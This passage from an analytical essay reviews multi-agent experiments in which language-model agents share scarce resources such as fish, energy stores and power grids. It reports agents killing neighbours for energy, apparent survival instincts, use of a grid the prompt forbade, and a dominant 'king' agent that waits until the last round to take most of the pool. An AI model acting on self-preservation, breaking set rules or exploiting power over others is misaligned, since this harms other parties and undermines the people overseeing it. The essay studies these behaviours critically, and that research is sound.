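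| Several levels of organisation for larger resources | Each building has its own sheet within an agreement for the whole estate |

Ostrom also studied failures. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, people took turns to cast large nets from the beach, but families kept adding nets until there were too many for the fish available. Officials had the power to limit the number, but influential villagers stopped them. Around the Turkish port of Bodrum, trawlers, small boats and charter boats competed for the same fish, and their owners had no effective way to agree on limits or settle disputes.

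The successful commons Ostrom studied refute the strongest versions of Hobbes's and Hardin's arguments, because groups enforced their own rules without an outside ruler. Hardin later said he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for Ostrom's principles. But Ostrom deliberately looked for commons that had lasted, so her cases don't show how often groups succeed. Some groups also partly relied on government. Water users near Los Angeles, for example, negotiated limits on pumping and had courts enforce them.

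The conditions for success are also less favourable to AI agents than Ostrom's general message suggests. The groups she studied ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource, and many expected their children to use it too. They also controlled who could join. Törbel's rules of 1483 denied grazing rights to outsiders even if they bought land in the village. The villagers kept strangers out instead of relying on scarcity to make them follow the village's norms.

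### What wins in the long run

Even if many norms can last for a while, competition might gradually remove the bad ones. The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a version of this idea in a December 2025 talk, arguing that many human values exist because groups that cooperate outcompete individuals who don't. Friendship helps people rely on one another, for instance, and anger leads them to punish cheats. If he is right, many competing AIs might develop values we would recognise.

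Millidge thinks scarcity produces norms only under several conditions. Agents must have roughly equal power, gain from dealing with one another, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. Cheating must also be possible, because values such as honesty would serve little purpose otherwise. Agents must also have limited computing power. A rule like "do not steal" saves them from working out whether each theft would benefit them.

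Suppose one theft in 50 would be profitable, with a gain of $20, and the computing needed to check each opportunity costs an agent $1. The agent would spend an average of $50 to find a $20 gain, so it does better never to steal. If checking costs only $0.10, the average falls to $5, and a purely calculating agent will start to check. Scarce computing power can therefore make an agent follow norms, but the effect disappears as computing becomes cheap.

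Millidge accepts that AIs might not meet his conditions. One AI might become much stronger than any other, though he points out that it could still be weaker than all the others combined. AIs might also read one another's internal states, which would make cheating difficult, or merge into larger minds instead of trading. One commenter on the talk objected that AIs could develop trust, reputation and coalitions without including people in them. This seems right, since the California miners cooperated well among themselves.

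The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more pessimistic about competition. In a July 2025 talk, he asked whether good values would survive even if people could give AIs any values they chose. He worries that good values could be a disadvantage in themselves. This worries him more than races that leave everyone worse off, such as arms races, because all sides would like to end those and may be able to negotiate.

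An agent with good values can't always copy what its rivals do to gain power and then use that power for good later. Many writers assume it can. Carlsmith calls this the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose two agents each earn 10 per cent a year on what they own. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its income on art and so grows at 9 per cent. After 100 years the first is about 2.5 times as rich as the second, and after 500 years about 96 times as rich. The art lover can keep up by reinvesting everything now and buying art later. But an agent that spends the same money on keeping people alive can't wait, because people need food every day.

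Carlsmith also describes locust-like agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Others can't negotiate with them to consume fewer resources, because consuming resources is what they want. An agent that refuses to lie or steal might also lose to less scrupulous rivals. If he is right, competition could select against the norms that the scarcity claim relies on.

Carlsmith doesn't think this outcome is certain. Locust-like agents would still need intelligence, and they might be conscious or cooperate with one another. One commenter thought it about 80 per cent likely that defenders would have the advantage in conflicts over space, which would let other values survive. Carlsmith expects that the best futures would require limits on competition, but he worries that anyone powerful enough to impose them might become a tyrant or halt progress.

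Millidge points out that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and suggests that AIs might invent something similar. Carlsmith replies to such arguments that a century or so of success is very little evidence about all possible political systems. His caution seems justified, since the competitors were all human and depended on human workers.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that rational agents must eventually agree on one ethics. They call this idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace without contradiction. People still disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need or rewards for effort, and more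 education and discussion don't settle this. They argue that societies hold together because conventions, courts and punishments let people live with such disagreements. Fear, self-interest, habit or respect for the process may lead people to obey a rule they dislike.

This partly supports the black-box claim, because agents can coexist peacefully without sharing values. But it makes "existing norms" harder to define, since an agent that behaves properly in one community may cause offence in another. Leibo and colleagues also think order depends on preventing any person or AI from gaining overwhelming power. If an AI can ignore punishment, they say people should build decentralised systems of feedback that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This answer doesn't explain how to build such systems.

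The evidence cited for lasting disagreement comes from people, who differ in upbringing, interests and experience. Copies of one AI model may disagree much less. For example, all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents chose M over Q, although neither letter was better.

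## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

The villagers of Törbel protected their pasture with fines and an official who looked for offenders. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI agents will protect a shared resource, sometimes without fines or officials. In these experiments, several agents, each run by a language model, draw on a resource such as a lake or an energy store over a series of rounds. The resource either regrows between rounds or can serve only a few users at once. The experimenters decide how scarce it is and record how long it lasts, how often the agents overload it, or how many agents survive.

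This design can test both the scarcity claim and the black-box claim. If scarcity is enough to make agents hold back, they should do so when the resource can't meet everyone's needs. If an agent's internals don't matter, different models should behave alike under the same conditions.

### GovSim and newer models

Most of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If the agents together catch 50 tons from a full lake, the other 50 grow back to 100, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. The stock never recovers if it falls below 5 tons. The agents choose their catches privately, then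 see what everyone took and discuss it.

Most of the fifteen models used up the resource, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, made it last all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, overuse by the four most successful models rose by about 22 per cent. When they asked models outside the group to choose a catch, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time.

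GovSim also tested whether a newcomer adopts the norms it finds. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing, and then a fifth joined them. The newcomer ran on the same model and faced the same scarcity, but it knew nothing of the earlier months and, unlike the other agents, was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. In one run it took a large catch at first, then cut back after talking to the others. Overall, though, the share of runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

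Newer models often do better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubled each round up to that limit. Five of the six models with detailed results, including GPT-5 and o3, preserved the pool in every run. The sixth, o4-mini, preserved it in 40 per cent of runs.

One of the five successful models was GPT-4o, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The game also seems easier. Each agent earns a point for every 3 dollars it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes another 3 dollars therefore earns 1 point but loses 0.75, so it gains little by being greedy.

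The restraint also depended on the agents having equal power. Borah made one agent a "boss", who chose after seeing what the others had taken, or a "king", who could also take everything that was left. Across the six models, the pool lasted in 90 per cent of runs with equal agents, 47 per cent with a boss and 23 per cent with a king. GPT-5 agents always preserved the pool with a boss and never with a king. Borah describes successful runs by GPT-4o and o3 in which the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. An agent that valued the pool only for its future income would do the same.

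### Scarcity without punishment or communication

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) removed both discussion and punishment and varied only how scarce the resource was. Four copies of a model played households that shared an energy store. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and produced 7.25 during the day, so together they were short by 11 kWh per round. They could store energy privately, contribute some to the shared store, switch off appliances or draw on the shared store. If the shared store ran out, they had to use the electricity grid.

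The researchers told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run. They warned that heavy use could reduce the store's future capacity, but didn't ask the agents to cooperate. The agents couldn't see one another's withdrawals and didn't know that the run would last 24 rounds.

The store held 60 kWh and regrew fastest when half full. The researchers measured depletion by how far it fell below that half-full level. If it ended a night at 15 kWh instead of 30, for example, the shortfall for that round was 0.5, and a store at or above 30 scored zero. The table gives the average shortfall over the whole run, with ten runs for each entry:

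| Fastest regrowth per round, when the households were short by 11 kWh | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

In the first two rows, the households could take everything they needed without running the store down, so the zeros there aren't evidence of restraint. In the other two rows, they had to hold back to preserve the store, and they mostly didn't. At the greatest scarcity, the store emptied or nearly emptied in 29 of 30 runs. This later harmed the agents themselves, since more than 90 per cent of their fallback energy came in the second half of the run.

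The language models drained the shared store, but they could have avoided it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what agents would do if each cared only about its own supply. Patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, would preserve the store at every level of scarcity. Less patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.90, would drain it about as much as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The models behaved as if they were impatient, but the researchers can't tell impatience from poor planning or a failure to coordinate.

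At the greatest scarcity, setting the models to reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, though neither change was statistically significant. A defender of the scarcity claim could reply that these agents weren't rational enough, but these results give that reply only mixed support, since more reasoning should then help.

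A better reply for the defender is that premise 4 assumes rivals can retaliate. These households couldn't identify who was overusing the resource, so nobody could retaliate. The experiment is evidence against the claim that scarcity alone produces restraint, but not against the claim that it does so when combined with enforcement.

### Adding punishment and shared rules

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents ways to enforce restraint. Ten agents fished in a lake that could hold 300 fish. If *R* fish remained after a round's fishing, the next round began with

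*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/300),

where *r* was 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Regrowth is fastest at 150 fish, when the harsh lake gains 15 per round and the rich lake gains 45. A sustainable catch is therefore at most 1.5 fish per agent in the harsh lake and 4.5 in the rich one.

The agents didn't know this formula. In each round they chose how hard to fish, saw how others had done, and could fine someone. They then proposed community policies and voted on them. In the settings Gupta and colleagues list, the punisher loses nothing by fining someone, so enforcement is easier than for a tenant who has to confront a queue-jumper.

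The researchers first ran the simulation with simple programs that copied whichever strategies had done well. When they switched off punishment in round 15, cooperation collapsed sooner and the fish ran out faster. In a test of different fines, larger ones generally made the fish last longer when the stock regrew at a moderate rate, although doubling the fine didn't double the benefit. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so it shows how punishment affects agents whose internals are built to copy success.

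They then used seven language models, with ten runs per condition. Some agents began with an altruistic rule, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Groups were all altruistic, all selfish or evenly mixed. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

In the harsh lake, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they began as altruists. The smaller models collapsed early regardless of how they began. In the rich lake, the smaller models often lasted longer when they began as selfish agents, because altruists sometimes fished too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds.

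In the rich lake, the choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, while the starting mix of altruists and selfish agents accounted for 2 per cent. In the harsh lake, the choice of model accounted for only 6 per cent, and differences in how models responded to the same mix accounted for a further 11 per cent. Harsher conditions reduced the differences between models, as the black-box claim would predict, but many of the groups became alike only in that they failed early.

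The researchers also tested three of the models without some of the social mechanisms. Groups that could vote on a shared policy but couldn't learn from their peers lasted an average of 27.1 rounds. Groups that could only learn from peers lasted 17.6, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2. A shared rule therefore seems to have helped more than copying successful neighbours, which can spread overfishing when overfishing brings short-term gains.

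The agents had no existing norm to follow and wrote these rules themselves. One DeepSeek-R1 group in the rich lake first recommended maximum effort, cut this to 0.6 by round 10, and by round 50 was proposing penalties for anyone outside the range from 0.6 to 0.65. Like the fishers of Alanya, they developed a norm by trial and error, which supports the weaker claim that agents sharing a resource can develop some norms.

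Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, went further by letting agents pass binding laws. Five agents shared a lake like GovSim's for twelve rounds, and each needed 7 tons of fish per round to survive. They could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect automatically if a majority voted for them. The laws could cap catches, share savings, and fine or expel agents.

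When the lake could yield 50 tons a round and the agents needed 35, the group lasted and nobody starved in 52.5 per cent of runs without laws and 75 per cent of runs with them. This difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the scarcest version, the sustainable yield fell to 28 tons, enough for only four agents, so the group had to save fish in advance, expel someone or let someone starve. All the agents avoided starvation in 2.5 per cent of runs with laws and in none without them.

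These agents had the kind of enforcer that premise 4 describes, because the software would carry out any valid law they passed. They did not agree, though, on the laws that might have saved them. Across all versions of the game, they often proposed to expel named members, but only 1.6 per cent of these proposals passed. The lake couldn't feed everyone, so this is a harder test than most norms have to meet. Still, the result shows that scarcity can make agents less willing to accept an enforcer if they expect it to act against them.

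### When learning makes overload worse

A shared resource can have too many users at once, as when several medical devices try to send data over one wireless channel. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. In each round, an agent either requested access or held back. If there was room for everyone who asked, those who asked gained a point and the rest lost one. If too many asked, the resource overloaded, and those who asked lost a point while the rest gained one.

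The agents ran on small language models from three families, GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. Each model saw how many agents had requested access in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate software, which knew the capacity, turned this prediction into a probability *f* that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition *p* between 0 and 1, and it requested access with probability

*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

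Suppose the prediction implies a 70 per cent chance of room. An agent with *p* = 0.9 mostly follows the prediction and asks 66 per cent of the time, while one with *p* = 0.1 mostly does the opposite and asks 34 per cent of the time.

Johnson compared populations of identical models with populations of diverse ones. In some populations, the agents' dispositions could change through a simple form of learning. In the most elaborate population, the models were diverse, and the agents could both learn and form groups with others of similar disposition.

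When the resource could serve fewer than four of the seven agents, identical agents that didn't learn caused the least overload, and identical agents that learned caused the most. Diverse agents that learned also caused a lot of overload, though less if they formed groups. The order changed when the resource could serve at least four. Diverse agents that learned then caused almost no overload, though slightly more if they formed groups. In a test with fifteen agents, groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve six agents and increased it by 8.9 points when it could serve ten.

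Johnson explains this by the size of the blocs that act together. When all seven agents make the same choice, demand swings between zero and seven. The groups usually split the agents into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent acting alone, so demand varied less. He compares the sums of the squared bloc sizes, which are 49 for a single bloc of seven and 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for the split.

Some agents did well even when the system failed. When the resource could serve only one agent, the grouped population overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the agents that followed their predictions won 84.2 per cent of the time. Under the scoring rule, an agent wins during an overload by holding back, so these agents probably won by staying out while the others crowded in. Too few agents learned this restraint to prevent the overloads.

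The best results under scarcity depended on Johnson's design choices. He knew the capacity and set the identical, non-learning agents to request access with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When there is room for two of seven agents, each requests access 2/7 of the time, and the resource overloads in about 32 per cent of rounds. Johnson also added the software for forming groups, and he leaves open whether agents would form such groups unprompted. The experiment therefore shows that learning under scarcity can make coordination worse, but it is weaker evidence on whether agents would adopt norms. Johnson also cites a check by Mori and others, in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game than less capable ones.

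### Different models, one lake

The most direct test of the black-box claim keeps the resource and rules fixed and changes only the model. Rehm did this with eight models from four companies. The table gives results for the lake that could easily feed everyone, with five runs per model. The last two columns are for games without laws:

| Model | Nobody starved, no laws | Nobody starved, with laws | Rounds with overfishing | Average survivors out of 5 |
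|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 5% | 4.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% | 7% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 21% | 3.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% | 23% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6 |

With only five runs each, the difference between 60 and 80 per cent means little, but the difference between 0 and 100 is hard to attribute to chance. The two models that scored zero without laws failed in opposite ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round, and its lakes lasted an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large 3's agents never overfished as a group, but on average more than three of the five starved beside a lake that could have fed them all. Someone who knew only the rules and the size of the lake couldn't have predicted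 either result.

Laws made the models more alike, and five of the eight then avoided starvation in every run. This is good evidence that institutions can make an agent's internals matter less. But the laws didn't help Mistral Large 3, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with them.

Success in an easy environment also didn't carry over to a hard one. GPT-5.4 Mini was perfect in the generous lake, where its agents took an average of 7 tons each, exactly what they needed. In the scarcest version without laws, its lakes collapsed after seven rounds in every run.

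The shared energy store experiment gives the black-box claim more support. All three models preserved the store when regrowth could cover their needs and depleted it when regrowth couldn't, though how fast it declined depended on the model. At the greatest scarcity, the runs that emptied the store took an average of about 20 rounds with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Grok-4.3.

Even the same model can behave differently if it reasons differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion between the agents and compared two reasoning methods. In the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that. In the second, each agent used its assigned role and the situation to work out how the group should divide the resource. With the same information available, the second method raised the total gain from 207 to 400.

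A one-sentence note can matter even more. In separate votes, Rehm asked agents whether they would support a law expelling themselves from a group whose lake couldn't feed everyone. Support was 2.5 per cent when a note told them to act in their own interest and 91 per cent when the note was about their duty to the community, though the lake and the law were the same.

### Scarcity or training?

When language models conserve fish in a shared lake, the reason may be their training rather than scarcity. They learned from human text that probably includes fishing rules, sermons, economics textbooks and discussions of Hardin and Ostrom. Developers then trained most of them to be helpful and avoid harm. A model playing a villager might conserve fish because good villagers do so in its training data, and it might do the same if fish were plentiful and nobody could punish it.

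Gupta and colleagues hid the payoff formula partly because a model that sees the payoffs may repeat a strategy it learned in training instead of working one out. But their prompts still described villagers, a shared lake and a community policy, which gave the models plenty of cues to what they had learned. By the end of the runs, models from the same company also tended to show similar levels of agreement on norms among their agents. The researchers suggest that each company's training affects its models' behaviour in a consistent way.

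A small hint can also lead agents to take less. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues reminded agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which helped it last an average of four months longer. The agents may have responded to the arithmetic, to an implied suggestion about what a responsible person would do, or to both.

Training could explain the failures too, because human writing contains greedy fishermen as well as careful ones. A model can also fail because it plans badly. In GovSim, the models that chose sustainable catches more often when tested alone also made the resource last longer in groups. So these experiments show neither that a fully rational agent would overuse a resource nor that scarcity makes agents behave well.

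To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare agents with different training in the same game. Gupta and colleagues suggest a comparison with agents that learn from rewards alone, which can be trained without human text. Researchers could also compare two copies of one language model, one trained to respect rules and the other only to earn points. They should first check that every agent can work out which strategy pays best, so that they don't mistake a miscalculation for defiance or obedience.

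The agents should then join a group that already has an arbitrary rule, such as "agents with even numbers may draw only in even rounds". The agents are unlikely to have learned this rule from human text, and following it isn't the same as conserving the resource. The prompts should describe units in a store and not mention villagers or fish.

Suppose that breaking the rule saves an agent waiting time worth 4 points, and that offenders have a 50 per cent chance of losing access to the store for five rounds. If a second store is open to everyone, losing access costs nothing, so it pays to break the rule. If there is only one store and each round's access is worth 3 points, losing access costs 15. The expected loss is then 7.5 points, so it pays to obey. In a third condition, there is one store but nobody checks who breaks the rule. The two explanations predict different behaviour:

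| Why agents follow the rule | Two stores, offenders may lose access | One store, offenders may lose access | One store, nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't afford to lose access | Break it | Follow it | Break it |
| Their training taught them to respect rules | Follow it | Follow it | Follow it |

The black-box claim requires every kind of agent to behave as in the first row. A mixed result would also be informative. If the copy trained on rules obeyed 95 per cent of the time in all three conditions, scarcity would explain little of its obedience. If the copy trained only to earn points obeyed 10 per cent of the time with two stores, 70 per cent with one store and 10 per cent when nobody checked, scarcity and enforcement together would have had a large effect. But even in the one-store condition with checks, 30 per cent of its choices would break the rule, although obeying would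 earn it more points. A regulator who couldn't tell the two copies apart wouldn't know which needed watching.

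## Experiments in which AI agents must earn what keeps them running

In another group of experiments, each agent has its own store of energy. Everything the agent does uses some of it, and the agent stops when the store is empty, so when energy is scarce, a bad trade-off can end its run. Some of the agents that shared a lake could also starve, but those studies mainly tested whether the fish would last.

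If the scarcity claim is right, an agent with little energy should avoid trouble because it can't risk losing what it has. Hume's account suggests a different result, since he thought desperate people would ignore the rules, as they do after a shipwreck.

### Sharing and killing where no rule forbids either

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which simple programs look for food on a grid. Their agents ran on language models. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. It could also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring. Masumori and Ikegami listed these actions in the prompt and explained that an agent without energy would die. They didn't give the agents a goal or forbid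 killing.

When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. In a longer test with several models and at most 60 agents, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents killed other agents. The GPT-4o agents killed occasionally and shared a lot, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often but shared little.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of more. An agent could last about 20 steps by staying still, or up to twice as long by killing its neighbour. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

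In a third test, the agents were told to fetch treasure. Nearly all the models did this reliably when the path was safe. When the path crossed poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed.

A single survival instinct can't easily explain the results of both tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed but usually refused to cross the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Refusing to cross might not show a wish to survive, since an agent that dies on the way can't bring back the treasure.

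### Obeying a ban at the risk of running out

The Sugarscape agents had no rule to break. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) added one. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, which took 12.5 units of power each. They could draw on a shared battery or use a city grid that supplied 10 units at a time. The prompt said that using the grid was forbidden because it took power from hospitals and homes, and called it "a major ethical violation". Nobody punished agents that used it anyway.

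In the scarce condition, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10. If each of the four took 2.5 units from the battery, they would all survive. Agents started with 15 units in the moderate condition and 30 in the abundant one, so in both they could survive without using either source.

The eleven models used the grid an average of 11.2 times per run in the abundant condition, 13.4 in the moderate one and 14.4 in the scarce one. Scarcity made rule-breaking somewhat more common, but the differences between models were much larger. In the scarce condition, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the grid 0.1 times per run and Gemini 2.0 Flash used it 36 times.

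The relation between scarcity and grid use also varied by model. Grid use rose steadily with scarcity for Gemini 2.0 Flash, o4-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill used the grid most in the moderate condition, at 23.2 uses compared with 18 under abundance and 21 under scarcity. Mohammadi and Yavari found no significant effect of scarcity on grid use for six of the eleven models.

Even where scarcity had an effect, it can't explain most of the violations. Agents running on o4-mini used the grid 34.2 times per run in the scarce condition and 26.6 times in the abundant one, when they had more than twice the power they needed. Under scarcity, a single use supplied enough power to cover the whole group's shortfall.

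Agents running on the obedient models often failed to survive because of their restraint. Under scarcity, only 45 per cent of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and 40 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents survived, while every agent running on the three models that used the grid most did. The obedient agents could have survived by dividing the battery equally, but they didn't manage to. Agents of all kinds almost never gave one another power.

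These results count against the scarcity claim. Some agents gained by breaking the rule, and no enforcer stopped them. Others obeyed even though they lost their place in the simulation by doing so, so scarcity wasn't why they obeyed.

### Helping others to keep running

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents pay for thinking. Their five agents ran on small models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. An agent paid for every token (a short piece of text) that it generated, including its reasoning. If its model had *S* billion parameters and it generated *T* tokens, it paid

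0.015 × *T* × √*S*.

A thousand tokens therefore cost a model with 4 billion parameters 30 units, and one with 9 billion parameters 45.

Agents earned energy by answering exam questions, each worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on its difficulty. If several agents answered the same question correctly, they split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, but it could start again if another agent donated some.

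In one version, the agents were prompted to maximise their own energy, and none donated anything. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the two larger ones lasted an average of 14 and 5 rounds. In the other version, the goal was to maximise the group's total energy. An agent running on the small model Gemma4-E4B used 29 per cent of its actions to donate, and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Nearly all the donations went to the two larger models.

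This was generous, but it probably didn't serve the group's goal. The largest model earned back only about 0.36 units for every unit it spent, so at that rate a donation of 100 units would have returned about 36 to the group.

Hansen and colleagues made energy scarcer by cutting the number of questions per round from 12 to 6. Agents with a selfish goal still gave nothing, and those with a shared goal donated about as often as before. Agents also got in one another's way more often by choosing the same question. With selfish goals, this happened 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8. But with the shared goal, two of the smaller models earned more per unit of energy spent than before, possibly because choosing between fewer questions used less energy.

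In another test, Hansen and colleagues made energy more plentiful by removing the extra charge for larger models, which at least halved the energy deducted per token for every agent. No agent ran out of energy or donated any, even with a shared goal. So scarcity made agents more helpful by leaving others in need of help, but only when the prompt told them to care about the group.

Would agents help one another without that instruction? In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave groups of six agents ways to work, trade and vote without telling them what economic strategy to follow. Each agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its language model. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there were only three puzzles a day. The agents elected a leader. In some groups the leader decided who got the puzzles,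 while in others the leader had no power and software assigned the puzzles at random.

Across the twelve main groups, the agents made 86 transfers of energy, although two groups made none. The average transfer was only 1.6 units, but in 34 cases the recipient couldn't have covered its next daily charge without the transfer, and 30 of those recipients were still running after the charge. The agents also made loans.

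In four other groups, agents could still see and transfer energy, but they kept running when it ran out. These groups made one transfer in total, compared with 41 in four otherwise similar groups where running out of energy stopped an agent. Agents still competed for puzzles, and would-be leaders promised puzzles to other agents 36 times, compared with 9 in the groups where agents could stop.

GPT and DeepSeek agents responded very differently to this change. On average, transfers fell by 19.5 per group among GPT agents but by only 0.5 among DeepSeek agents. Promises of puzzles rose by an average of 13.5 per group among DeepSeek agents and didn't change among GPT agents. Each average comes from only two pairs of groups, but predicting one model family's response from the other's would still be risky.

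Zhang and Shang also ran one group with no puzzles, and its agents talked and held elections but gave one another nothing. All six stopped because they reached a separate limit on calls to the model, and they still had energy left, so the run doesn't show that agents need work they can earn from before they will trade.

### Does more scarcity mean more cooperation?

Cooperation could also rise and then fall as scarcity increases. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports this pattern among 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents gathered food on a grid and had to use a fixed amount of it every turn to stay alive. When this amount was 2, they completed 11 trades in one run and 12 in another. In single runs at higher amounts, they completed 12 trades at 4, 29 at 5, 16 at 6 and 8 at 7.

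The number of trades may have fallen at the end partly because the agents died sooner. When they needed 7 units of food per turn, the run lasted 20 turns instead of 60, but they made 0.4 trades per turn, about twice the rate when they needed only 2. The peak at 5 comes from a single run, so it could be due to chance.

The table compares this study with the other four:

| Study | What became scarcer | Cooperation | Rule-following | Steady or reversed? | Differences between models |
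|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Energy on the grid | Three of eight models killed for energy, two shared it | No rule against killing | Unclear, because the tests differed in other ways too | Attacks in 0 to 83% of trials |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | Starting power and the shared battery | Almost no gifts in any condition | Average uses of the forbidden grid rose from 11.2 to 14.4 | Steady for some models, reversed or flat for others | 0.1 to 36 uses per run under scarcity |
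| Hansen and colleagues | Questions to answer, from 12 to 6 a round | With a shared goal, donations hardly changed | No separate rule tested | No clear trend, but no donations when tokens were cheap | Small models outlasted larger ones |
| Zhang and Shang | Energy, by making agents stop without it | Transfers rose from 1 to 41 | Too few broken promises to tell | Only two conditions | GPT changed its transfers, DeepSeek its promises |
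| Pasichnyk | Food, by raising the amount needed per turn | Trades rose from about 12 to 29, then fell to 8 | No rule tested | Reversed, though partly because agents died sooner | Only one model |

Scarcity can increase or reduce cooperation. Some scarcity can increase helping, because agents can rescue one another only when someone is in danger. When there isn't enough to keep every agent running, some models attack and others share. There is less evidence on whether agents follow existing rules under scarcity, since only Mohammadi and Yavari tested a ban at several levels of scarcity. Their average result goes against the claim that scarcity makes agents follow norms, but the ban carried no penalty, so it is a weak test of premise 4.

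### Does stopping matter to a model?

When a simulated agent runs out of energy, the software stops prompting the language model for that agent's next move. The model still exists and may be generating moves for several other agents. Running out is therefore a loss only if the model treats it as one. The agent's behavior might instead come from the model continuing a familiar kind of story, in which starving characters fight over food or give it away.

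Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the prompt, telling each agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 per cent to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50. They suggest that GPT-4o had attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, which faded when it learned that the danger was only part of a game. This is possible, but the added sentence didn't change how much energy the agent had or what would happen when it ran out. If GPT-4o was acting out a story, and the sentence changed that story, that would explain the result at least as well.

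The samples are also small. The results are consistent with six trials per model. If that is the number, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Masumori and Ikegami checked whether the word "kill" explained the attacks, and found similar behaviour when the prompt said only "attack". They leave open whether the agents had real goals or were matching patterns.

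*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes the second view, treating models' talk of self-preservation as an echo of human writing about survival. It reports that 10 of 12 models talked more about self-preservation when their prompts were longer, and that most did so less under prompts designed to constrain such talk. But a model can also echo stories in its actions, and an agent that robs its neighbour because that is what happens in stories still deprives the neighbour of energy.

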